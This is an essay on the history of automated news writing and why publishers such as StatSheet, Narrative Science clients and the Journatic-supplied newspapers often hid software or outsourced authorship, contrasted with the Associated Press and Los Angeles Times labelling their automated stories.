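# Why publishers concealed automated journalism, and what that history predicts for AI disclosure

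## How software writes news, and what it means to disclose it

Automated journalism is news text that software produces, either by filling templates with data or by using a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and composes new text word by word. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) traces the practice back almost half a century, to a program that turned the output of weather models into written forecasts using about eighty stock phrases. Financial news companies such as Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg have long used templates to turn press releases into alerts for their clients. From 2010, automated stories also reached sports fans and ordinary newspaper readers. They covered ball games, company results and earthquakes, and later local news. Many of the publishers that ran these stories did not tell readers that software had written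 them.

News publishers' silence about automation is relevant to AI developers, who make public promises of transparency that no law obliges them to keep. Publishers faced a similar choice earlier, when they had to decide whether to disclose a machine's part in a product even though doing so might put customers off. How well their behaviour predicts that of AI developers is debatable. Laws requiring labels on machine-written news are also recent and few, so much of the evidence on whether firms obey such rules comes from older labelling requirements.

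### From a data table to a sentence

A template system selects prewritten sentences by rule and fills them with data from a database. The simplest needs only one sentence with gaps. Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the football example "PLAYER scored for TEAM in the MINUTE minute." With one row from a match database, this becomes "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute." Ken Schwencke, who wrote the programs behind the Los Angeles Times's automated crime and earthquake reports, told Columbia Journalism Review that the code was "embarrassingly simple".

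A longer story takes more work because the software has to determine what the story is about. A baseball box score, the table of statistics from a game, contains many numbers that don't matter to the story. *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* (Gordon, 2009) describes how StatsMonkey, a program that students and professors at Northwestern University built in 2009 and that grew into the company Narrative Science, first finds what matters. The program imports the box score and the play-by-play record, calculates how much each play changed a team's probability of winning, and marks the plays that changed it most.

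Next it needs an angle. *System and method for using data and angles* (Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues, 2013), the patent that came out of this work, describes a library of angles, such as a rout, a pitcher's duel and a come-from-behind victory. Each angle has conditions that the data must meet. A come-from-behind victory might require that the winners' chances were below some level late in the game. Several angles often fit the same game, so each also has an importance value, for instance from 1 to 10, which the software uses to choose between them. The story then includes the chosen angle and the plays that satisfied its conditions. A few facts go in whatever the angle. Hammond told Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*, that a baseball story has to mention the pitcher's performance no matter what else happened.

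The software generates the wording only after it selects an angle. Because the angle contains no text, the same game can be a "come from behind victory" for one team's supporters and a "heartbreaking last-minute defeat" for the other's.

Readers would soon tire of the same sentence for every goal, so programmers write several. Xiaomingbot, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance that had written more than 600,000 articles by 2020, has multiple templates for each type of event and picks one at random (Xu, Cao and colleagues, *Xiaomingbot*, 2020). Another rule allows a stronger verb, such as "overwhelms", when the scores are far apart. *Systems for dynamically generating and presenting narrative content* (Allen, 2015), a patent from the sports-data firm StatSheet, describes labeling each variant of a phrase with a tone, such as positive or apathetic, so that the software can keep to one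 tone throughout. But James Kotecki of Automated Insights, as StatSheet was later called, warned in *Communications of the ACM* that changing one word or adding an adjective can create a factual error.

An earnings report is a good place to watch the rules at work. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began automating these stories in 2014 with a program from Automated Insights called Wordsmith, and Nieman Reports annotated one about the delivery company FedEx. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research had supplied the figures. The ones that matter here are these:

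| | FedEx reported | Analysts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Net income for the quarter | loss of $895 million | |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.66 | $2.70 |
| Revenue | $12.11 billion | $12.39 billion |

AP journalists had decided in advance that the story should lead with net income and compare it with the same quarter a year earlier. FedEx had made a profit in that earlier quarter, so the story opens with a loss that follows a profit. Another rule compares earnings per share with the forecast. The figure was $2.66, four cents below the forecast of $2.70, so it counted as a miss. The journalists also had to set exact ranges for large and small gaps, and Wordsmith uses measures like these to decide whether a miss belongs in the headline. The AP's approved vocabulary for a miss includes "misses" and "falls short of". The software chooses between them at random, with the odds favouring "misses",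 but this time it chose the other phrase: "FedEx reports fourth-quarter loss of $895 million, falls short of forecasts." Revenue was about 2 percent below its forecast. Because the story had already reported one miss, a separate check on the flow of the text added "also" to the sentence about revenue.

For the first quarter of the project, AP editors read every story before publication. After that, most stories went to the agency's customers without an editor reading them, some a minute after the data arrived.

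The AP told Nieman Reports that it had traced only two published errors to the program itself. Errors usually come from the data. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven, but the figures Wordsmith received did not reflect the split. Netflix's share price had more than doubled since January, but a doubled price divided by seven is 71 percent below where it started, and Wordsmith reported a 71 percent fall. Most human reporters would have questioned that number, but nobody had written a rule for implausible ones. Allen's patent contains a similar small error. Its sample sentence names the Boston Celtics as the home team and Madison Square Garden, where the New York Knicks play, as the venue.

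Template systems also omit anything missing from their data. Gordon's example was a 2003 Chicago Cubs playoff game, famous for a fan who reached for a foul ball and knocked it away from a fielder who might have caught it for an out. Box scores don't record what fans do. The automated FedEx story likewise gave no reason for the weak revenue, while a separate article by an AP reporter cited lower fuel surcharges and a strong dollar, among other things.

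### What a language model does differently

A language model can write a news story without stored sentences or a table of data. Developers train it first on an enormous quantity of web pages, books and encyclopaedias, and then on examples of instructions paired with good responses (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025, *Natural Language Generation*). Anyone can then type in a request. An editor could paste in FedEx's press release, or the minutes of a council meeting, and ask for 300 words. This removes the main limit on template systems, which work only where somebody keeps clean, structured data.

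Using a language model also removes the link between each sentence and its source. In the FedEx story, every figure came from a known field, and an editor could trace a wrong one back to the data or the rule. A language model produces wording that is probable given its training and the request, but probable wording can be false. If the editor asks why revenue fell, the model may take the reason from the press release or invent a plausible one, which researchers call a hallucination. Van Miltenburg and Lin note that rule-based text tends to be accurate but not always fluent, while text from neural networks tends to be fluent but not always accurate. In 2025 they knew of no way to guarantee both.

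The best available figure for how often invented facts reach print comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, to sort newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. They then checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. Of the first group, 41 percent contained at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, compared with 5 percent of the second. Language models probably don't account for the whole gap, because a newspaper that prints a model's draft without correcting it may be careless with the rest of its copy too. Newer models may also invent less.

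Language models also make it harder to say what a publisher should disclose. Disclosure is easy with a template system, because the software assembles the whole text. But a reporter may use a language model to fix the grammar, rewrite two paragraphs or draft the entire article, and a reader who sees "AI-assisted" can't tell which.

### Forms of disclosure

Readers seldom notice on their own that software wrote an article, so they depend mostly on publishers to tell them. In 2015, The New York Times published an interactive article on the best and worst places to grow up, with paragraphs that changed according to the reader's county. Nieman Reports found that many users did not notice that software had assembled the text.

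Disclosure means telling readers, on or near the story, that software wrote all or part of it. The most conspicuous way is a machine byline, placed on the line that names a story's author. The cryptocurrency site CoinDesk marks AI assistance with the byline "AI Boost", according to Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing*. A footnote is easier to miss but has room for more detail. The AP's footnote named both the software company and the supplier of the data. A vendor credit puts the software company's name where the author's would normally go, which helps only readers who know what the company sells.

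A few publishers rely on a site-wide policy page to disclose their use of AI. Among 200 American newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed its use, and two prohibited it. The detector had flagged at least one article in each of the 200, including the two with a ban. It can be wrong about a single article, but a general policy is still a weak guide to who or what wrote a given story.

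The last form is a machine-readable mark, either a tag in the page's code or a statistical pattern in the wording, that other software can detect. Readers see it only if a browser, search engine or social network displays it. Strictly speaking, neither a policy page nor a hidden mark is disclosure on its own, because a person reading the story sees neither.

Even people who favour disclosure disagree about whose name belongs in the byline. Tal Montal and Zvi Reich of Ben-Gurion University studied 174 automated stories from 12 websites for *I, Robot. You, Journalist. Who is the Author?*, and recommended that the byline of a fully automated story name the software vendor or the programmer, with a detailed note alongside. Kelly McBride, an ethicist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, disagreed in an interview with Poynter (2016). She argued that bylines exist for accountability,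 and that a reader with a question wants to reach an editor, not the programmer. She preferred a plain statement that a computer program wrote the story, with an editor's address. McBride's approach seems better, at least where the aim is to inform readers, because a programmer's name on its own looks exactly like a reporter's.

### Degrees of non-disclosure

Non-disclosure is publishing machine-written text without saying so, whatever the motive. Some forms are worse than others, but the ranking depends on the measure. Montal, interviewed for *When data writes…who is the author?*, ranked them by how much a reader can learn. If a story has no explanatory note, a byline naming the vendor or the algorithm counts as partial transparency, a byline naming the news organisation counts as low transparency, and a missing byline counts as no transparency.

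The ranking changes if bylines are judged by how much they mislead. Omitting the byline withholds the author's identity without stating anything false. A vendor's name is accurate, but most readers would take "Automated Insights" for a small news agency or a research firm. "Staff" is more misleading because it suggests that employees wrote the story. A real reporter's name attributes the story to a particular person, who may object. Fast Company Middle East reports that journalists at The Sacramento Bee objected to having their bylines on text that AI had mostly written. An invented reporter's name is the most misleading. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper called the Argonaut that seemed to be entirely AI-generated, with made-up reporters, and they could find no details about any of its staff.

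A human byline on machine-written text does not by itself mean that the publisher concealed the software. When an earthquake shook Los Angeles in March 2014, the Los Angeles Times published a report online within about three minutes under Schwencke's byline. Slate (2014) called his program, Quakebot, the real author. But Schwencke had built Quakebot and looked over the text before publishing it, and Montal and Reich put the paper's Quakebot stories in their top category for disclosure, which requires a full note about the software.

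Concealment is a narrower term than non-disclosure. It applies only where the silence is deliberate or the story credits a person who did not write it. Publishers can also fail to disclose for innocent reasons. Newspapers have long run short routine items without a byline, and an editor who adds automated weather reports may simply follow that practice. Sometimes the publisher doesn't know that a freelancer or guest columnist used a language model. Other people in the business think of the software as a tool. Most of the editors, managers and developers whom Montal and Reich interviewed saw no need for a special credit on automated stories, because they considered the programmer or the organisation to be the author. They still believed that readers had a right to know. Only seven people were interviewed, mostly from organisations that already disclosed, so their views are probably a poor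 guide to publishers with something to hide.

A firm can also disclose its automation in some places but not others. Hammond explained Narrative Science's methods to Paskin on the record in 2010, but the fans who read its football stories apparently never noticed that software had written them.

Detectors can't separate the innocent cases from the rest, and Russell and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about anyone's intent. Anyone can check a false credit on the page, but showing that a silence was deliberate takes further evidence, such as a contract that forbids the vendor to name its client, an internal message, or an account from someone who took part.

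## 2010 to 2013: Sports and earnings stories for unnamed clients

### StatSheet and the 90 percent goal

In March 2010 Robbie Allen, founder of the sports-statistics firm StatSheet, wrote on his blog about the automated posts he was developing. Adweek reported in *My Goal...* that he wanted at least 90 percent of readers of the first version to think a human had written them. That November StatSheet launched 345 websites, one for each men's basketball team in the top division of American college sport. Software wrote every story on the sites.

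Each site had its own web address, such as BlueDevilDaily.com for Duke University. Randall Stross wrote in a New York Times column, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *When the Software Is the Sportswriter*, that the separate addresses made each site seem devoted to one school's fans. The software also wrote a different account of the same game for each team's site, flattering that team. Allen saw the best opportunity at small colleges. He told Stross that large sports media companies ignored at least 200 of the schools, and that adding them cost nothing once the algorithm existed.

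The writing was readable but odd. In *Robots write on Penn Basketball* (2010), The Daily Pennsylvanian, the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, found nouns and verbs "often out of whack" on the site about the university's team. In *Get with The Program*, Sports Illustrated quoted a recap that began, "Providence fan sentiment has accelerated over the last two games."

Allen was open with journalists about the automation. He jokingly called the sites his "Robot Army", and in a TechCrunch interview that Slashdot picked up in *Replacing Sports Bloggers With an Algorithm* (2010), he said that people did nothing except create the algorithms. Maurer's *StatSheet introduces robot sports journalism covering college basketball* reports that StatSheet had raised $1.3 million that August, and Allen was asking colleges to license the sites. Automation was the selling point for these investors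 and customers, and the goal of fooling 90 percent of readers was a measure of how well the software wrote. Basketball fans who found a recap through a search engine had probably never read TechCrunch, so Allen could be open there and still fool them.

Readers will keep believing that a human wrote a story only if nobody tells them otherwise. Coverage of the launch doesn't mention a notice on the team sites, though they may have carried one. If they didn't, Allen's stated goal makes the omission look deliberate. That would be concealment, but a weak form of it, since anyone who looked up StatSheet could learn that software wrote the stories.

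In December, however, he told Sports Illustrated that 80 to 90 percent of readers would give no thought to who or what wrote the stories. If he was right, a notice saying the stories were automated would have done StatSheet almost no harm. He seems to have changed his mind by the time he told Poynter (2014) that people who know a story is automated look for faults in it.

StatSheet became Automated Insights in 2011. The company earned its money from advertising on its own site and by July 2012 was beginning to sell stories to other organisations, according to Lever (2012), in *New reporter?*. It still wrote separate versions for each team's fans. That year's Super Bowl was played in Indianapolis, about 900 miles from New England's stadium. The location was correct in the version for New York readers, but in the version for New England readers, their team lost "at home".

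### Narrative Science and its clients

Narrative Science, the company that grew out of StatsMonkey, wrote for other publishers from the start, so what readers learned depended on its clients. It had three clients when Bachman profiled it in *Are Sportswriters Really Necessary?* in 2010, but he named only the Big Ten Network, a sports channel that a college athletic conference runs with Fox. Neither company would say what the network paid. Stuart Frankel, Narrative Science's chief executive, was more open about the method: "There's no human author and no human editing."

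Bachman printed the openings of three reports on one baseball game and invited readers to pick out the automated one. The other two came from the universities' sports offices. The comparison was fair because the network had relied on those offices for its game summaries before it bought the software. It had never sent reporters to most of the games, which its director of new media called "logistically impossible". Kristian Hammond, Narrative Science's chief technology officer, told Paskin that the network asked for something nice about a Big Ten team even when it lost to a team from outside the conference.

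The network doesn't appear to have hidden the software. Adweek's *StatsMonkey Caught In The Wild* noted that searching the network's site for "Narrative Science" brought up all the automated stories, which implies that they carried the company's name. The football fans who apparently never noticed the automation may therefore have been reading stories that credited Narrative Science, a company few of them could have heard of.

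By September 2011 Narrative Science had 20 customers, as Lohr (2011) reported in *In Case You Wondered, a Real Human Wrote This Column*. One was Hanley Wood, a trade publisher for the construction industry, which bought monthly reports on more than 350 local housing markets and paid less than $10 for each article of about 500 words. Hanley Wood had collected the housing data for years but thought writers too expensive. Another customer, the Big Ten Network, reported that traffic to its football coverage had risen 40 percent in a year. Its digital chief gave some of the credit to the automated updates, because Google ranked new material on popular subjects highly.

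Forbes began using the software for previews of company earnings in August 2011, according to a timeline in Columbia Journalism Review. It ran them under the byline "Narrative Science", the name of the software's vendor, as Smithsonian Magazine noted in *Is the Future of Journalism Computerized?*.

Frankel wouldn't give Lohr the names of several other clients that were still experimenting, including newspaper chains that wanted automated summaries of youth sports and of local companies' results. In April 2012 Wired published a long article on Narrative Science, and Daily Intake News later reprinted its opening as *Can an Algorithm Write a Better News Story Than a Human Reporter?* (2015). When the Wired article appeared, the company was producing a story about every 30 seconds, a rate of around a million a year. The stories ran at Forbes and at other "Internet media powers", many of which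 were "keeping their identities private".

It is hard to tell how much unlabelled news that phrase covers. Smithsonian Magazine put the number of clients at about 30 and wrote that most of them used the software for internal memos. It only presumed that news organisations preferred to keep quiet. The number of stories is a poor guide too, because they included stories on 370,000 Little League baseball games in a single year, according to Lever. A client could also refuse to let Narrative Science name it for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting competitors to know about a trial. But a publisher that wanted to stay unnamed could hardly print the vendor's name on its stories, because anyone could then have identified it with the search that Adweek ran on the Big Ten Network's site. Some of the unnamed clients therefore probably published automated stories without saying so.

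### The Journatic affair

The Journatic scandal of summer 2012 was mostly about text written by people. Journatic, a Chicago company founded in 2006, sold newspapers routine local items such as police reports, school sports results and property sales. In *Journatic busted for using fake bylines* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2012), its founder, Brian Timpone, said that 140 workers in the Philippines gathered and formatted information, which 200 American freelancers and 60 full-time staff assembled into stories. He maintained that the Filipino workers did no writing, but when Sarah Koenig, a producer at the radio programme This American Life, asked one of them whether he wrote the stories, he said yes.

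Software played a smaller part. The Christian Post's *Fake bylines cause stir in US news industry* reports that Koenig said on air that a computer sometimes wrote a couple of paragraphs, which a person then edited. Mike Fourcher ran Journatic's editorial side for ten weeks. In *Identity crisis*, he told Sheffield (2012) that the company had described algorithms that produced much of its content before he took the job, but that he found something completely different when he started. So Journatic had exaggerated its automation to a recruit, while its customers' readers knew nothing about the company.

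The Journatic affair belongs in a history of automated journalism because the newspapers were buying what Narrative Science sold, large amounts of routine text at a few dollars an item, and had to make the same decision about telling readers where it came from. Journatic paid writers $4 for a story that took about 20 minutes and $2 for one that took ten, Poynter (2012) reported in April. TV Technology's *Newspapers outsource local journalism to the Philippines* gave a figure as low as 35 cents for work done abroad. These are wages rather than prices to the client, and many of the items were short, but Hanley Wood's $10 articles weren't obviously a better bargain.

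The Chicago Tribune saved money by cutting jobs. In April 2012 it announced that Journatic would take over TribLocal, its network of suburban papers and websites, and the Tribune's parent company invested in Journatic. About 20 of TribLocal's 40 staff lost their jobs. A Tribune executive said the new arrangement produced three times as much content.

Readers weren't supposed to know about Journatic. An employee told Anna Tarkov, writing for Poynter (2012), that managers had instructed staff "time and time again to protect the Journatic identity". Staff had to say they were calling for the newspaper and get a temporary phone number with a local area code. Timpone denied that senior managers had ordered the local numbers, but said clients decided how the writers should identify themselves. If so, the newspapers helped maintain the impression that local reporters were at work. Tim McGuire, a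 former editor of the Minneapolis Star Tribune, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public that this was deception by the newspapers.

The story came out because of one freelancer, Ryan Smith, who had joined Journatic in January 2011 at $10 an hour. By the end of that year he was worried enough to contact Michael Miner, the media reporter at the Chicago Reader. After Journatic learned that someone was talking, its executive editor emailed staff telling them not to speak to reporters and offering $50 to anyone who reported an inquiry. Timpone later said the company was only trying to prevent comment during its negotiations with the Tribune. Miner's article appeared in April 2012 and drew some attention, but Smith thought it too little and went to This American Life. Koenig's report, *Forgive us our Press Passes*, aired at the end of June.

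The broadcast revealed that stories had run under invented names such as "Ginny Cox" and "Jay Brownstone". Newspapers then checked their own archives. The San Francisco Chronicle found 32 items by "Jake Barnes", the name of the narrator of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, all from a contributor who had also written 105 under his own name. (Invented authors would appear again a decade later, on the website of Sports Illustrated among others.)

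Timpone gave two reasons for the aliases. Google News listed only stories with a byline, and angry homeowners had sent lawyers after BlockShopper, Journatic's sister company, which reported property sales. He insisted that only BlockShopper had used aliases. In mid-July Poynter (2012) showed that this was false. It found 342 stories about school sports, crime and election results under the fake name "Chad King" on the Houston Chronicle's neighbourhood websites, and 11 more under the name of a copy editor who said she hadn't written them. After Poynter asked about the King stories, Journatic changed most of the bylines to "Journatic News Service" and published no correction.

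Concern about homeowners' lawyers can't explain a false name on a school sports report. Smith thought the aliases hid that the writers weren't local, Rappler reported. But someone with direct knowledge of the process told Poynter that "Chad King" was an internal placeholder, never meant for publication. Fourcher, who had quit in protest and had little reason to defend the company, also blamed carelessness. Either way, the false names seem to have started with the supplier, and some of the newspapers complained when they discovered them, according to Lever. But the newspapers chose not to explain Journatic's part in the work, and Smith later argued that their own reporters could easily have investigated the company, as Poynter (2012) reported.

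The newspapers condemned the false bylines at once but were slower to stop using Journatic's copy. The Tribune's editor said the bylines violated the paper's ethics policy and opened an investigation, but TribLocal kept using Journatic. The Chicago Sun-Times left immediately, citing the bylines, although it was already winding down the contract because its rival had bought into the company. GateHouse Media, which used Journatic at 28 papers, also left. It complained that its staff spent too much time fixing errors, Poynter (2012) reported. The Houston Chronicle apologised, and its owner, Hearst, began correcting the archive.

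The Tribune suspended Journatic only on July 13, when it learned that a TribLocal story about a high-school pitcher contained one quotation taken from another paper and one the writer had made up. The boy's father had read the story and realised nobody from TribLocal had interviewed his son. Four days later the campaign group Free Press (2012) delivered more than 20,000 petitions to the Tribune's parent company, which, like Hearst, was still using Journatic at other newspapers.

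Journatic laid off staff in August as its workload fell. In December the Tribune resumed using the company for community listings and similar items, which independent copy editors would check, according to MediaPost's *'Chicago Tribune' & Journatic Join Up Again*. The paper's own reporters and freelancers would write every story that carried a byline.

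## 2014 to 2016: Some publishers label their automated stories and others do not

### Quakebot's closing line

The newspapers that bought Journatic's copy kept quiet about where it came from, but the Los Angeles Times was open about using Quakebot, its earthquake program. Ken Schwencke, a reporter and programmer on the paper's data desk, told Beaujon (2014) that he started working on Quakebot after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

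The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) emails an alert when its sensors detect an earthquake. Quakebot reads the alert and checks whether the magnitude is high enough to be news. If it is, the program writes a short post, makes a map, saves both as a draft in the paper's publishing system and notifies the copy editors that the story is ready. A person then presses "publish".

The program became famous in March 2014, when its post about an earthquake went online three minutes before the Los Angeles Daily News's story and nine minutes before LA Weekly's, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014). The post ended by naming the USGS as its source and adding that "this post was created by an algorithm written by the author". That made Schwencke's byline accurate, because readers could see which part of the work was his. Beaujon called the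 note "unusual", which suggests that journalists rarely saw one.

Readers couldn't tell from the line how carefully anyone had checked the post. In May 2015 sensors in Northern California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS wrongly reported three earthquakes in California, of magnitude 4.8 to 5.5. Quakebot drafted a story about each, and the paper published all three. Andreas Graefe, who wrote the *Guide to Automated Journalism* for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, blames an editor who trusted the program.

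In June 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. LAist noted that the program had its own byline by then. The Los Angeles Times deleted its tweet about the earthquake and posted another, which iMediaEthics (2017) reproduced. The new tweet explained that an algorithm called Quakebot wrote such stories from USGS alerts and that this alert was wrong. The mistake would have been harder to explain if the paper had hidden its use of the software.

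### The Associated Press's footnote

The AP sells news to other publishers and broadcasters, so its decision to automate affected far more readers than Quakebot did. At the end of June 2014, it told customers that software would eventually write most of its stories about American companies' earnings. Its reporters had been producing about 300 of these each quarter. With Automated Insights' software, the agency expected to publish up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long, according to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. In the same announcement, the AP promised to label the automated stories.

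Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, had begun testing automation in December 2012. Five reporters worked on the project, and during the trial journalists checked the automated stories against the companies' press releases before publishing them. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that the stories began going straight to customers in October 2014. The AP was producing more than 3,000 a quarter by January 2015 and 3,700 by June, and Ferrara expected 4,700 by the end of the year.

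Ferrara told Graefe that the share of earnings stories with errors had fallen from about 7 percent to about 1 percent, mainly because software doesn't mistype or transpose digits. But when Graefe searched Google for the footnote's wording together with "correction", he found thousands of corrected stories. Most of the errors were small, such as the wrong location for a company's headquarters. Both accounts could be true, because 1 percent of 3,700 stories is 37 a quarter, and many websites may carry the same story. Graefe could run his search only because the AP labelled its stories, which made the software's mistakes easier for outsiders to find.

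The footnote on a January 2015 story about Apple began "This story was generated by Automated Insights" and named Zacks Investment Research as the source of the data. In the same month Poynter (2015) quoted a note on a General Electric story that read "generated automatically by Automated Insights". The word "automatically" helps readers who don't recognise the company's name. Graefe doubted that readers understood the shorter version, but it linked to an explanation of the process on Automated Insights' website.

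When a story combined automated text with a reporter's work, the AP changed the opening of the footnote to "Elements of this story were generated by Automated Insights." Graefe's example is an October 2015 report, published under a reporter's name, on a fall in Exxon's profits. Readers could learn from the note that software had contributed, but not which sentences it wrote.

The AP also couldn't make its customers keep the footnote. "I can't control every customer and member," Ferrara told Poynter (2014), though he hoped they would keep the line. By January 2015 the agency was encouraging customers to pass the explanatory links on to readers, according to White in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Graefe's search for the footnote's wording suggests that many websites kept it, but such a search can't find stories from which editors had cut it.

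The AP had used automated text before the earnings stories. During the previous football season, Automated Insights' software wrote weekly descriptions of players' performances for a website that the AP hosted for newspapers. Colford mentions these descriptions but doesn't say whether they were labeled.

### Tom Kent's checklist and his forecast

In *An Ethical Checklist for Robot Journalism*, Kent (2015), the AP's standards editor, draws on the agency's experience to list ten questions for editors considering automation. Several are practical, such as whether the data are accurate, whether the newsroom has the right to publish them, and who is watching for errors that software could repeat in thousands of stories. Kent advises having a person check every story at first and moving to spot checks once the system has proved reliable, as the AP had done.

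One of the ten questions is "Will you disclose what you're doing?" Kent says publishers should at least tell readers that the story was produced automatically. He thinks it better to add a link that identifies the data supplier and the automation company and explains how the process works. The AP's footnote provided most of this additional information, but the version without "automatically" arguably fell short of Kent's minimum because it lacked a plain statement that software wrote the story.

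Another question is whether editors could defend the way a story was written. Kent imagines a publisher whose software plays up the goals in children's soccer matches and plays down the mistakes, and asks whether the publisher would be prepared to disclose that. Under this rule, StatSheet would have had to explain why its sites flattered each team for its own fans.

Kent also wrote most of *Robot journalism*, the guidance on automation in the Online News Association's ethics code, which treats disclosure as one of the fundamental issues. Neither document was binding on publishers. Lucas Graves, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, put the case more bluntly in an interview for *The AP Considers Ethics of Robot Journalism with Automated Insights* (Doll, 2015), saying that outlets that don't disclose their algorithms "need to be asking themselves why".

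Kent told Graefe that the debate over how to credit automated news might be temporary, and that once automation became standard, some publishers might choose not to reveal which parts of a story software had written. Poynter had suggested in 2014 that notes like the AP's could help make the technology seem normal to readers and wary journalists. If both were right, labels could help make automation so widely accepted that some publishers would stop using them.

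Later evidence partly supports Kent. Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that American newspapers rarely disclosed their use of AI. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because many of Automated Insights' clients already weren't disclosing their automation in March 2014, when automated stories were still a novelty.

### How 12 websites credited their stories

Montal and Reich studied 174 automated stories on 12 websites and found no common way of crediting them. Poynter (2016) reports that some stories had no byline, some credited a human author and others credited the newsroom. Montal said in *When data writes…who is the author?* that bylines varied even among the sites with a full disclosure note, naming the news organisation, the software company, a human reporter or, in Quakebot's case, the program itself.

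The researchers rated both the AP and Forbes as fully transparent. That rating required an explicit note, so by then Forbes must have been giving readers more than the "Narrative Science" byline.

These practices often differed from what Montal and Reich's interviewees thought was right. Most interviewees suggested crediting the programmers, according to Poynter, but some of the sites credited a software vendor, a bot, or nobody.

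Most of the interviewees worked for organisations that already attached a full note to automated stories, which was more disclosure than many of them thought necessary. But they also believed in the reader's right to know, and a story with no byline and no note plainly fails to respect it.

The study probably makes publishers look more open than they were. Montal and Reich could include only sites they had solid information about, so a publisher that had successfully hidden its software could not have been in the sample. *I, Robot. You, Journalist. Who is the Author?* also mentions a "general reluctance" among news organisations to be identified with automation. The study is good evidence that known users of the software credited it inconsistently, but it can't show how many publishers concealed their use of it.

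### Why these two organisations could afford a label

Ferrara told Poynter in 2014 that the AP wanted its footnote for "full disclosure more than anything", and that as a journalist he thought more transparency was better. There's no particular reason to doubt him. The AP and the Los Angeles Times also had little to lose by being open, which seems to have made the decision easier, though neither said so.

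Most of the automated stories were additional coverage. The AP went from 300 earnings stories a quarter to more than 3,000, so roughly nine in ten covered results it would not have reported before. The AP said it cut no jobs and that automation freed about 20 percent of the time its staff had spent on earnings reports.

The Los Angeles Times had a similar experience with its Homicide Report, a blog intended to cover every killing in Los Angeles County. Before the blog began in 2007, the printed paper covered only about a tenth of the county's nearly 1,000 homicides a year. Staff couldn't keep up, and the project stopped in 2008. It returned in 2010 with software that wrote a brief item on each death from the coroner's records, and reporters chose which cases to investigate further. Smithsonian Magazine's *While LA Journalists Hid Under Desks, a Robot Wrote a Story* reports that Schwencke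 called the paper's use of automation "supplemental".

A label on stories like these doesn't lead readers to ask whose job the software took. The Chicago Tribune was in a much worse position. About half of TribLocal's staff had lost their jobs when Journatic took over, and an honest note on Journatic's stories would have reminded readers of the layoffs.

Having a stake in the software probably also encouraged publishers to label their stories. The Los Angeles Times had built Quakebot itself, so it had no outside supplier to hide, and the closing line advertised its own programmer's skill. The AP bought its software, but it had also invested in the supplier, Automated Insights, whose name then appeared on thousands of stories. That investment may have made the footnote more attractive, though it is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Kent wrote in early 2015 that the AP had "previously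 invested" in the company. If the AP had sold its stake by then, it no longer had that motive when it was still using the footnote in October.

Both organisations also had established names. A reader who trusts the AP on company earnings has little reason to care who typed the figures, whereas StatSheet's new sites depended on sounding as if fans had written them. The AP was also protected because it reached most readers through other publishers. If readers disliked the footnote, the newspapers that printed it would be affected first, and they could remove it.

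The AP and the Los Angeles Times both used automation to add coverage, and both had established names. They also had a direct interest in the software and employees, Kent and Schwencke, who were willing to explain it in public. Adding coverage can't have been enough to make a publisher label its stories, because the newspaper chains that approached Narrative Science in 2011 wanted summaries of youth sports and local companies' results, much of which they probably weren't covering, and they still stayed anonymous. An established name can't have been enough either, since the Chicago Tribune had one and kept quiet about Journatic.

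## The commercial reasons for staying silent

### Robbie Allen's explanation

In March 2014, the week that Quakebot became famous, Robbie Allen of Automated Insights told Poynter (2014) that his software would write about a billion stories that year, up from 350 million in 2013. Some news sites ran its stories on company earnings without crediting Automated Insights, and Allen said his interviewer might have read some without realising it. He wouldn't name the clients, and said each site decided for itself whether to credit his company.

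Allen thought crediting the software could do harm. Readers with a bias against "robot stories" were "much more critical of automated content", he said, because they wanted to find the software's bugs. He added that clients might fear that Google would rank their pages lower if it detected that software had written them. Allen thought this fear was mistaken, since Google looked for quality whatever the source.

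Neither reason came from a publisher. Allen himself made the argument about readers, and he was guessing, or at least speaking loosely, about what his clients might think of Google. James Kotecki, his head of communications, later agreed with him about readers, and Tow Center's *For News Consumers* quotes his conjecture that knowing a story is automated can "prime readers to look for signs that a robot wrote it". But Kotecki's view is hardly independent, and early experiments found that a label made little difference to readers' ratings.

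It is also unclear how many clients kept quiet. Matt Sutton, a journalism student, wrote that April in J-Source, a Canadian publication about journalism, that "most" of the outlets that ran automated stories did. He gave no count, and the wording in the Poynter interview he relied on was only "some". Sutton noticed that Automated Insights' website listed Yahoo, MSN, USA Today and the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL as "partners and customers". So at least some of the clients Allen wouldn't name to a reporter were on his own company's website, although the list didn't show which of them bought news stories or whether they labelled the stories as automated.

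### Contracts, staff and human names

A confidentiality agreement would explain why a vendor refuses to name its clients. Narrative Science also kept quiet about many of its customers. But no such agreement between a vendor and a news publisher seems to be public, so we can only infer from the vendors' behavior that contracts required the silence.

A clause that stops the vendor from naming its client does little to explain why the client stayed silent. The client can still label its own stories, and Allen said that choice was the client's. The clause would exist because the client wanted secrecy, so it can't be the reason the client wanted it. A clause that bound the publisher could explain the silence, and a vendor might want one to protect its trade secrets. Montal's *When data writes…who is the author?* gives trade secrets as a reason why owners of these algorithms don't like to reveal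 how they work. But telling readers that software wrote a story doesn't reveal how the software works, and the AP even named its vendor on thousands of stories.

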